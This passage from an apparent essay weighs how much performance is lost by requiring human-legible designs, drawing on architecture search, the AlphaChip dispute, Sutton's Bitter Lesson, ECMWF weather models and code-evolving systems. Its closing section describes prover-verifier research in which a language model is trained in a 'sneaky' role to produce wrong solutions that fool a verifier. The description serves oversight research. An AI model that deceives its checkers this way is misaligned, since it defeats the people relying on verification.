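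Making all four stages share the two further settings removed six of the 16 free choices and changed the errors hardly at all, for both the average network and the best. Requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the one before improved them substantially. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, adds that increasing the depth from stage to stage also helped. In the best networks, the width of block j came close to a straight line,

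width = w₀ + w_a × j

An engineer can use these rules to lay out a network for a new computing budget. Radosavovic and colleagues named the resulting family RegNet and compared it with EfficientNet, a family that Google scaled up from a network found by automated search. They report that, with comparable training and the same amount of arithmetic, RegNets were more accurate and up to five times as fast on GPUs. EfficientNet still did better among the smallest networks, which fits the evidence from phones.

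*Revisiting ResNets* (2021) took ResNet, a human design from 2015, and raised its accuracy on the ImageNet picture test from 79.0% to 82.2% just by training it with newer methods. After small changes to the architecture and better rules for enlarging it, the researchers matched EfficientNet's accuracy with networks that ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips. EfficientNets still needed fewer weights and less arithmetic.

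In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt entirely from standard parts and reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNetV2, which came partly from a search, had reached 87.3% a year earlier with a smaller network. ConvNeXt's main competitors were Transformers, which people had also designed, so the result shows little about search except that the leading designs no longer depended on it.

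### Architectures proposed by language models

In July 2025, a Chinese group announced ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents that proposed architectures, wrote the code and trained small language models to test them. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, and the group claimed to have found 106 new designs that beat human ones. The gains were small, and picking the best results from so many trials favours designs that scored well by luck. No outside group appears to have published a re-test with new training runs.

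*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system in which an agent builds the search space and an evolutionary algorithm searches it. The system's developers ran a kind of check that was missing from many earlier papers, replacing evolution with random search while keeping the starting architecture and training the same. Evolution and random search each won on three tasks. The developers suggest that the agent's space contains many strong candidates, as the 2019 re-tests found in spaces built by people. If so, the agent has taken over the more valuable part of the job, which is designing the space. An outsider could test this by comparing random networks from the agent's space with random networks from a good space built by people.

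Processor design offers a similar example. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a Berkeley system that uses AlphaEvolve to write rules for what a processor's cache should discard. On workloads from Google's data centres, it took two days to beat the best earlier rule by 5.3%. On an older benchmark that researchers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. The workloads differ in other ways too, but the architecture re-tests would suggest a smaller gain over a more polished baseline.

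### The AlphaChip dispute

Before a factory can make a chip, someone has to decide where each part goes. The large parts, mostly blocks of memory, are called macros, and their positions constrain everything else. In *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers described a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small logic cells, and the system receives the reward

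−(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ set the importance of crowded wiring and crowded parts. Google claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on all the key measures.

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's published code in 2023, after rebuilding some parts that Google had not released. They compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps some that make the result worse, much as STOKE does with programs. Annealing generally scored better than Google's code on Google's own objective, and the commercial tool usually produced better finished layouts. The group also found that Google's code used an initial layout from commercial software and gave worse results without one. Google disputes that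 this matters. In 2023 Kahng withdrew an approving commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021.

Google's researchers replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip blocks before it sees a new one. They added that the group had used about a twentieth as many machines to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on older types of chip. These objections are serious because a learning system that gets less practice usually does worse. However, Google had earlier written in the notes with its code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. Google's pre-trained model also wasn't public when Kahng's group ran its tests.

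Tom's Hardware reports that AlphaChip has produced layouts for three generations of Google's AI processors, and that DeepMind calls these layouts "superhuman". DeepMind has said that their wires were 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter in successive generations than those in its own engineers' layouts. But Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and prominent critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that placement algorithms now routinely outperform human designers. If he is right, beating the engineers doesn't show that AlphaChip beats other software. Markov has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools and claims power savings of up to 25% for its customers.

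It is reasonably settled that Google's public code, trained from scratch at the smaller scale, generally did worse than annealing and a commercial tool on public test chips, and that Google thinks AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture. Because Google keeps the chip blocks and its engineers' layouts confidential, outsiders can't check the 6.2% figure or tell whether annealing would have done better on those blocks with the same computing time.

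### Legible architectures and opaque weights

If a random network matches a searched one, the search wasn't needed, but nobody can explain the random network either. The re-tests by Li and Talwalkar, Yu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues therefore reduce the gain credited to search without measuring how much accuracy is lost by using only designs people understand. RegNet's developers came closer to measuring that loss by comparing networks that follow simple rules with networks that don't. Following the rules hardly reduced accuracy, although a long search through the unrestricted space might still find a more accurate network that breaks them.

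Even then, people can understand only the architecture. An engineer can explain why a RegNet gets wider from stage to stage and predict roughly how well a larger one will perform, but its learned weights are as hard to interpret as those of a searched network. None of these comparisons measures how much accuracy people give up by using a model whose predictions they can follow.

A stronger baseline can widen the gap between the best layouts and the ones people understand. Simulated annealing's placements come with no more explanation than AlphaChip's, so the layouts people understand in this dispute are those made by engineers. If annealing or a commercial tool beats AlphaChip on Google's processors, the engineers' layouts trail the best available by more than the 6.2% DeepMind reported. But nobody has reported how much of that difference the engineers could recover by studying the machine's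 layouts and trying again.

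## The bitter lesson as historical evidence

In the architecture re-tests, random choice did well largely because people had already put good networks into the search space. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks such advantages are temporary. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. If so, designs that people understand might fall further behind every year. But his essay is about where a program's knowledge comes from, and he doesn't discuss whether anyone can understand the program.

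### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform those that can't.

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that applies more computation to search and learning, which he says are the only two methods that seem to scale without limit.

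Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, early systems used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and learn the probabilities from recordings, outperformed them. Deep learning has since reduced the role of human knowledge further. In computer vision, researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks now do better with much less built-in knowledge.

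The history does not fit the bitter lesson neatly, because the chess program Deep Blue and the speech system Harpy both combined human knowledge with a lot of search. Deep Blue's 1997 evaluation function had thousands of features that its makers chose and tuned with a grandmaster's help. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which met the US defence department's targets in 1976, searched a network that its developers had compiled from hand-written pronunciations.

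Sutton offers several reasons why researchers resist the lesson. Time spent on one approach is unavailable for the other, and people become committed to the one they have invested in. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. He thinks the deeper mistake is to look for simple accounts of space, objects or other minds, because these things are endlessly complex. He would build in only the methods for discovering them.

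### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton returned to the subject in 2025, when language models had become the best-known product of large-scale computation. *The Era of Experience*, an essay he wrote with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits and that agents would have to learn from the results of their own actions. That September, Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it was an interesting question whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use huge amounts of computation, but they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

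This makes the lesson harder to test, because the same success can be cited as support for it now and as evidence against using human knowledge later. It makes little difference to legibility. People can read the text used to train a language model but not the resulting weights, and they wouldn't be able to read the weights of an agent that learned everything for itself either.

### From the history to a price of legibility

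The source of a design's knowledge doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Many learned database indexes are easy to understand, while Cubic, a hand-written congestion-control algorithm, is hard to understand when many computers run it at once. A simple learning method can also produce a result that is hard to understand, as AlphaZero's did.

The historical comparisons also don't hold effort fixed, which is necessary to measure how much performance is lost by requiring a design people can understand. The winning method usually arrived later and used far more computing power, and Sutton says that built-in knowledge helps when computing power is fixed. His examples therefore show gains over older human designs without isolating the effect of legibility. The Stockfish tests come much closer to measuring that effect in chess, one of his four fields, because they ran both evaluations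 in the same engine.

The essay does give a reason to expect the lead of illegible designs to grow as computation gets cheaper, but that reason holds only if legible designs can't use the extra computation. Some legible designs can. Chess programs improved for decades as processors got faster, because they could search deeper with the same hand-written evaluations.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. His essay, *A Better Lesson*, argues that the successes Sutton lists still needed a great deal of human ingenuity, but in a different part of the work. Image-recognition networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so they don't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each position. People designed that structure, and Brooks thinks learning it from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also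 choose the rest of the architecture, the training procedure and the labelled pictures. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that humans are out of the loop.

He adds that some networks perform worse because people left knowledge out. A few pieces of tape made one network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know stop signs are red. He also objects to the resources that networks use. Chips are improving more slowly, the largest training runs are beyond the budgets of universities, and a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own lesson is that researchers should count all the resources a solution requires.

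In *The Wrong Classroom*, Bailey (2019) reads Brooks as denying that any of these successes came purely from search and learning. Sutton can accept that, since he himself says that modern vision networks use convolution (the repeated filters) and certain invariances. The best answer to Brooks is that some human work is much more reusable than other work. A hand-designed edge detector helps only with pictures, while an improvement to a learning algorithm can help with pictures, speech and Go. A reader replying to Brooks adds that hand-designed image features proved worse than filters learned from data. Even the structure Brooks thought impractical to learn became optional. From 2020, vision transformers, which build in much less of it, matched or beat convolutional networks after training on about 300 million pictures. Convolutional networks made from standard parts then caught up, so the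 built-in structure did no lasting harm.

The answer doesn't refute Brooks's point about expense, and it misses a difference that matters for legibility. Brooks says that labelling more pictures builds in knowledge just as much as writing a stage that corrects for coloured light. But an engineer can inspect and test the hand-written stage on its own, and can't locate what the network learned from the extra labels.

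### How much progress tracks computing power

Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the part of Sutton's argument that concerns computation. (Neil Thompson is an MIT researcher, not the Thompson who evolved the tone circuit.) They collected records from five fields and fitted

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

so that b is the gain from ten times as much computing power.

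| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% | 33 |

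Because performance improves with the logarithm of computation, steady improvement needs exponential growth in computation. The error of US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Between 1956 and 2017, the computing power used for forecasting grew nearly a trillion-fold. This supports Brooks's worry about expense as much as Sutton's optimism.

The percentages probably overstate the effect of computation alone. Computers and algorithms improved over the same years, so a fit on computing power also includes the effect of better algorithms. Neil Thompson and colleagues concede that their figures implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. They defend a causal reading by pointing out that weather agencies run experiments before buying bigger machines, and that organisations wouldn't have spent so much on computers that didn't help.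 These arguments are persuasive that computing power helped, but not about how much. They also mention a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, several years before Deep Blue did it with vastly more hardware.

Some of the data are limited. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power used. The drilling result covers only one of the four companies the researchers intended to study. They dropped two for lack of data and a third because its records looked implausible. They also removed a downward trend before calculating the result, because companies drill the easy wells early.

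The weather and oil rows are the most useful for judging legibility, because there the computers were solving equations that people had derived from physics. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computation, and forecasters used much of their extra computing power for finer grids. These designs made use of growing computation for decades without being replaced by learned ones. The study therefore supports Sutton on the importance of computation, but it does not support the idea that only general learning methods can exploit it.

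### Two weather models side by side

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs a physical model and a learned one every day. The physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them, with simplified formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to predict the next six hours, and so on. ECMWF began running AIFS operationally in February 2025 and that July added an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes.

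ECMWF (2026) reports that the learned model does better on most variables, with errors typically 5% to 15% smaller in the medium range (a few days to about two weeks ahead). Haiden (2026) gives more detail on temperature in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*.

| What the models forecast | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 10% to 15% better, but worse in mountainous areas |
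| Temperature about 1.5 km up, five days ahead | Error about 10% smaller |
| Rain and snow, medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Height of ocean waves, medium range | Error about 10% smaller |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Error substantially smaller |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Error generally larger, because AIFS makes them too weak |

The IFS's forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year on average, so the learned model's lead equals ten years or more of past progress. Beyond three days ahead, successive AIFS forecasts of the temperature 1.5 km up also fluctuate about 20% less than those of the IFS.

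The learned methods have a much smaller advantage in forecasts three or four weeks ahead. ECMWF runs a competition for machine-learning forecasts at this range, and 42 teams took part over its first two 13-week periods. The entries improved on physical models most clearly for rain. For temperature and pressure, machine learning helped only when it was used to correct existing forecasts. Many of the best entries used a physical model's output, and it was difficult to beat even the average for the time of year.

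The headline gain for temperature also depends on which physical model the learned model is compared with. Haiden shows that the German weather service's ensemble beats the IFS on near-ground temperature for the first four days, mostly because its software keeps adjusting parameters in the physical model to reduce recent errors. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) also notes that ECMWF doesn't generally lead other centres on surface weather, especially at short range. ECMWF has tested similar tuning, for example of how readily plants lose water, and plans to introduce it in 2027. Haiden puts the improvement at about 10% for the ensemble. If that holds up in daily use, a physical model with better-chosen parameters would recover much of the learned model's lead, and those parameters would still have physical meanings.

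However, people only partly understand the IFS. ECMWF's staff can often trace a change in its scores to a change in the model. After the 2026 upgrade, Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, attributed better forecasts of wave height to including surface currents, and better forecasts of temperature 1.5 km up partly to a new treatment of rising air. But the IFS has long underestimated the highest temperatures in heatwaves. ECMWF has investigated this several times and found no clear cause, according to Magnusson (2026) in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*.

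### Record-breaking weather

In the two European heatwaves that Magnusson examined, around London in May 2026 and Angers in June, the learned forecasts were closer to the observed temperatures at short range than the physics-based ones, and the learned ensemble gave the stronger warning five to eight days ahead. Learned models might be expected to fail when a record is broken, because they are trained on only a few decades of weather. This evidence covers only two cases from one summer. Over those three months, two-day forecasts of midday temperature were too cold over France in the physics-based IFS and too warm over Germany in the learned AIFS.

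The results of larger studies seemed to conflict until researchers looked at the scoring. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In an invented example, a day has a 10% chance of reaching a record 42 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 36 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 36.6 °C, so a model trained this way never predicts the record. A physical model simulates one possible future, so it might predict 42 °C on about one such day in ten. Over 100 such days, with no further information about which will be hot, it would catch about one of the ten records and raise about nine false alarms. Counting only the days when a record fell makes the physical model look better, although neither model has more information than the other.

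*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) finds this pattern in real forecasts. The IFS predicts records much more often than the learned models, and it has an advantage when researchers score only the extremes that occurred, as an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues did. When the score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, the learned models usually win. The forecasts contain similar amounts of information, and most of the difference in ranking comes from how often each model predicts extremes relative to how often extremes occur.

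*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removes that difference by converting every model's single forecasts into calibrated probabilities before scoring them. After this conversion, two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed even at record-breaking thresholds.

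Ensembles can be compared directly because they already give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on record heat over land in every region and at every lead time tested. They still did better after the researchers statistically corrected the IFS forecasts. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most variables and lead times, not only heat. This is good evidence that learned models can forecast beyond local records. They are still weak on cyclone strength, though, and ECMWF also lists very local extremes, such as cloudbursts over mountains, among the AIFS's known problems.

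### What the learned model takes from the physical one

The AIFS depends on the IFS for its training data and for the starting point of every forecast. It trains mainly on ERA5, a record of past weather that Pinnington (2026) describes as more than 50 years of observations blended with physics. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, which ECMWF fills by running a physical model and correcting it towards the measurements. The AIFS and the IFS both start each forecast from the analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that ECMWF produces by the same process.

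In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which changed the analysis. When it tested the existing AIFS on the new analysis, errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%, although the weather hadn't changed. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining the network with five months of data from trial versions of the upgrade. When the last training step used only those data, the network either overfitted or failed to learn the new behaviour, so the team mixed in older data. The new AIFS still did up to 30% worse than its predecessor on Arctic temperatures when each was scored against the analysis it had started from. When scored against observations, the learned ensemble was still generally better than the upgraded IFS on Arctic temperatures.

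People have also put some physics into the network by hand. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that physical constraints, some as simple as a rule that rainfall can't be negative, substantially improved the model's rain forecasts. With few firm constraints between variables, the AIFS has occasionally predicted rain without cloud. The improvement runs against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a program back, though two years is too short to test a claim about the long run.

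The first AIFS also had a fault in its physics that its good scores did not reveal. It did not correctly reproduce the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and its vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Noticing this required knowing what the circulation should look like. The 2026 version corrects the fault, but ECMWF says the correction did not directly improve the forecast scores.

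The closest weather equivalent of Sutton's learning from experience would be a network that learns from raw measurements. ECMWF is developing one, called AI-DOP. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a research project that has shown medium-range forecasts can be made this way. Until a system like this matches the AIFS, the learned forecasts owe part of their success to the physical model they beat. ECMWF says it wants to combine learned and physical forecasting, and it is working on an ensemble in which the AIFS steers the large-scale weather patterns and the IFS fills in the detail.

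### The fields missing from Sutton's list

Sutton's four fields all come from AI research, and learning from large amounts of data or self-play eventually did very well in each. Chess and Go have exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly. People recognise speech and objects without being able to say how, so researchers had little to base hand-written rules on. Sutton leaves out fields with neither feature. Engineers still work out the stresses in a bridge from equations, and people still design encryption methods and error-correcting codes from mathematics. Linux's default congestion control and most of the rules in compilers are still hand-written.

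The list also leaves out general methods that had plenty of computation and still disappointed, because nobody remembers them as a lesson. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with enough computation keep winning, but asks which problems this holds for. Sutton doesn't answer that in his essay, and "in the long run" sets no deadline, so his defenders can describe any exception as a field where general methods haven't won yet.

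A fairer test would pick the fields before anyone knew the outcome. Someone could list the largest uses of computing power in 1990 and count how many have since moved to learned methods. No such count appears to exist, and the result would depend on when it was done. Weather forecasting, for example, would have been a clear exception until about 2022.

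## Experiments that demand a readable design and measure the loss

Few experiments keep the task and the effort the same and change only whether the design has to be readable. More often, researchers convert a trained neural network into rules, or search over short programs instead of network weights, and compare the result with whatever network is available.

### What theory says about the size of the loss

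A legible design can't beat the best design overall, but that leaves open whether the loss is tiny or enormous.

An invented example gives a feel for it. Suppose there are N possible designs, whose scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best score is then above the average by about

σ√(2 ln N)

The best of 10¹² designs is about 7.4σ above the average. If one design in a thousand is readable, and readability is unrelated to quality, the best of the 10⁹ readable designs is about 6.4σ above the average. Excluding the other 99.9% of designs therefore lowers the best result by about 1σ. Whether that matters depends on the field. For image recognition, the accuracies of the random networks that Yang and colleagues trained suggest that 1σ is about a quarter of a percentage point, or one picture in 400.

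But legibility is probably related to quality, which can greatly change the loss. If legible designs score one σ higher on average, the loss nearly disappears. If their average is the same but their scores vary only half as much, because they can't use the odd interactions that make the best designs good, the best legible design is only about 3.2σ above the average, and the loss is over 4σ. The loss could be even larger if a handful of designs are far better than a normal distribution allows, since a random thousandth of the designs would probably include none of them.

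The example also assumes that somebody scores every design, which is impossible with 10¹² circuits. A search that can score 10,000 designs still gets 10,000 tries if it draws only readable ones, so under the same assumptions it loses nothing. Real searches also build on earlier candidates. A language model can make a sensible change to a short program, which may help a search over code, while a search over network weights can use gradients to work out which way to move every weight at once. We can't determine from theory which advantage is larger.

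### Neural networks turned into trees and formulas

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. To turn a controller's neural network into a decision tree, software records what the network does in many situations and fits a tree to that data. It then runs the tree as the controller. The tree's small mistakes lead to situations the network never reached, so the software runs the network on those situations, adds its outputs to the training data and fits the tree again.

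*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes a system called Metis and applies it to two kinds of network software.

Metis replaces the neural network with a decision tree in systems that make decisions on one device, such as a video player. For systems that plan routes across a whole network, it keeps the neural network and ranks its decisions by how much they mattered. This explains the neural network's decisions after the fact but doesn't provide a readable replacement.

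Metis's developers report almost no loss of performance from the trees. One of the systems they converted was Pensieve, the video scheme that did not clearly beat a simple rule in the Puffer trial. A tree can therefore match Pensieve without being close to the best video scheme available.

*Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* turns a learned congestion controller into formulas. It divides network conditions into regions, fits a formula in each, and uses a small classifier to choose which formula applies. The paper reports that the formulas kept the neural network's performance and often improved on it. Improvement was possible because the neural network was not the best possible controller, and a simpler rule may cope better with conditions missing from training. Because a better neural network could exist, the experiment also sets no lower limit on how much one would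 gain.

NVIDIA's engineers distilled a congestion controller for a different reason. Their neural network was too slow for a network card, which has to decide within microseconds. In 2022 they reported that converting the network into decision trees made each decision 500 times as fast with a negligible effect on quality, and they ran the trees on network cards in a live cluster. This is the strongest of the three results as engineering because the trees controlled real traffic, but the engineers didn't need the trees to be readable.

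None of these projects appears to have tested whether an outsider could predict what the distilled controller would do. Metis's developers give four examples of using its output to design, debug, deploy and adjust network software, which is some evidence that it is useful, at least to them. The formulas' developers claim only that the formulas are "potentially improving practitioners' understanding". A short formula is easy to read, but an engineer also has to know when the classifier will switch to another formula.

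### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg is short enough for readers to judge for themselves. When a job arrives, Borg has to choose a machine for it. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. DeepMind's technical report on AlphaEvolve gives the machine's score as

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

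and a higher score is better. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would use up processor capacity and memory at the same rate. A job that takes half of each scores −3. A job that takes 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, and it would leave a machine with idle processors and hardly any memory for another job to use. The 0.7% of computing resources that Google recovered had been stranded in this way.

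Google also had a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. DeepMind says Google preferred the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. By that account, choosing the legible design meant no loss in performance, though DeepMind gave no figures for the neural policy, and a better-trained one might have outperformed the code. Nobody tested whether Google's engineers understood the rule, but an engineer can work out from the formula how a change in a job's memory would affect where it goes, which meets the definition of legibility. An engineer can't tell from the formula why all four terms should count equally.

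### Compiler rules from Magellan

Google's Magellan can be compared with a neural network the company already had, from its MLGO project, for deciding when a compiler should inline a function. Magellan's rule for making programs smaller has 143 lines of code, while the hand-written rule in LLVM has 2,115. Chen and colleagues report that Magellan's rule reduced the size of more than ten production programs by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. It also did slightly better than the network on four versions of a search application from successive months.

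The readable rule therefore won by about a quarter of a percentage point, but the two designs had not received equal effort. Google had trained the neural network about two years earlier, using a method that scored samples of a program's parts. Magellan scored the finished program, which was closer to what Google wanted to improve. A neural network retrained today on Magellan's objective might beat the readable rule.

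In Magellan's own experiments, widening the range of candidates improved the result. When Magellan could use only the 38 measurements that Google had prepared for the neural network, it made the search application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's rule did. When it could examine the program in any way the compiler allows, it started worse but reached 5.23% in the same day and a half. Both versions produced ordinary C++, so the wider range didn't make the code unreadable. Letting separate software tune the constants while the language model wrote the logic reduced the share of candidates that failed from over 65% to 13%.

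Chen and colleagues can explain how Magellan's rule differs from LLVM's. When the aim is a small program, LLVM's rule mostly avoids inlining. Magellan's readily inlines any function that the program uses only once, because this removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. They warn that a short rule isn't necessarily easy to maintain, since LLVM's rule has to serve several purposes and theirs only one. They didn't ask other compiler engineers to explain or modify Magellan's rule.

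Making programs faster was harder. One search got stuck with programs 2.4% slower than those LLVM's rule produced, and another, using a newer language model, had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. Giving the newer model the older one's best rule as a starting point produced a gain of 0.61%. In a third task, deciding the order in which a compiler assigns values to registers, the search settled on giving every value the same priority. That policy is about as legible as a policy can be, and it came within 0.15% of the hand-written rule.

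### A penalty for long code in ArchAgent

Magellan's code is readable mainly because people chose C++ as the search space. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) pushed for readability directly. They report in *ArchAgent* that some early versions of the system's cache rules had thousands of changed lines that were difficult to understand. They asked the language model for shorter code, lowered the scores of long candidates and discarded those over a limit. They say this made the rules much easier to explain.

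The researchers didn't report how well the search did without the penalty, so their results don't directly measure how much performance is lost by requiring a legible design. With the penalty, the best policy for the standard SPEC programs made a simulated processor 8.0% faster than the textbook rule, which discards whatever has gone unused longest. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy designed by people, made it 7.0% faster than the same rule.

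Although the policy's code was short, Gupta and colleagues still had to find out why it worked, so they switched on its new mechanisms one at a time. Two of them supplied most of the gain. One makes frequently used data harder to evict, and the other makes the cache less likely to accept new data when it is missing many requests. Two others did almost nothing alone and helped only in combination with the rest. They had to do this analysis by hand and expect it to remain a bottleneck.

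They then let the search change only 13 constants in the policy, separately for each program. This gained another 1.5%, more than all the new logic had, though part of the gain may be overfitting, because the search tuned and tested the constants on the same recordings. The logic stays as readable as before, but nobody can say why a given program does best with a given set of numbers. Dwivedula and colleagues' cache rule, with its 20 points for each past request, has the same weakness.

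Simplifying the policy helped on recordings from Google's data centres. Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than the textbook rule on these recordings. The search started from Mockingjay's code, removed its central components and ended with a simpler policy that ran 8.2% faster than the textbook rule. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this policy does well partly because it updates its predictions whenever the program requests data, while older policies update theirs only when the cache discards something. That explanation is plausible, but they tested individual mechanisms in the SPEC policy, not in this one.

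### Readable schedules for factories

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a fixed series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often rely on simple rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, describe a system called ProRL that searches for short programs to switch between five such rules. One program it found chooses the job with the most work remaining whenever

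1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. The other three measure how evenly the remaining work is spread. If the condition fails, a similar formula determines which of two other rules is used.

A factory manager could check this arithmetic, and would recognise whichever rule the program picks. Predicting when it will switch is much harder, because a change in one measurement can cancel a change in another. The program is more legible than a neural network, but I would not expect

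 a manager to foresee its choices without a calculator.

Hu and colleagues report that ProRL's programs beat both the traditional rules and neural schedulers on eight public sets of problems. On large problems, the programs came close to a standard solver that had an hour to work, and sometimes beat it. They also show theoretically that a program with enough nested conditions can get close to the best possible way of switching between the five rules. This result doesn't cover schedules that no combination of the five rules would produce, where an unrestricted neural network could have an advantage. Hu and colleagues argue that factory operators need to understand a schedule before they will trust it, but they tested the programs on benchmark problems, not with operators.

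A second project, *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), uses a trained neural network to guide a search for scheduling programs. A language model writes the programs, and the search shows it cases where a program and the network disagree. The program doesn't have to imitate the network, because the search picks the winner by the quality of its schedules.

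On random problems with ten jobs and ten machines, the average finishing times were:

| Method | Finishing time |
|---|---|
| Program evolved with a neural adviser | 913 |
| Best program evolved without one | 921 |
| Best traditional rule | 955 |
| Better of two neural schedulers | 977 |

The readable program's schedules finished about 6.5% sooner than those of the better neural scheduler, and the program itself ran several times as fast. Taken at face value, requiring a readable design produced a gain instead of a loss. But the neural schedulers also lost to a traditional rule, so they are a weak stand-in for the best unreadable design. The neural adviser contributed under 1%, about as much as the reported variation for the programs evolved without it. The researchers call the programs interpretable because they are code, but their comparisons measure only schedules and running time, not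 how well people understand the programs.

Some searches over code yield hardly any gain. *AgentServeSim* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) used a language model to improve hand-written policies for how a server handles requests from AI agents. The new policies shortened the average job by 0.5% and 2.8%, but the simulator that scored them differed from real servers by up to 5.5%. Such errors may largely cancel when the old and new policies run in the same simulator, but a 0.5% gain needs a test on real servers before the readability of the code matters.

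### Mathematics solutions that people tried to check

The prover-verifier experiments are unusual because they tested people. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large language model, the prover, alongside a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it rated as convincing. The next verifier trained on both kinds, so it had to learn to detect the latest misleading solutions.

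The aim was a prover and verifier with two properties that language models can only approximate. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to deceive it.

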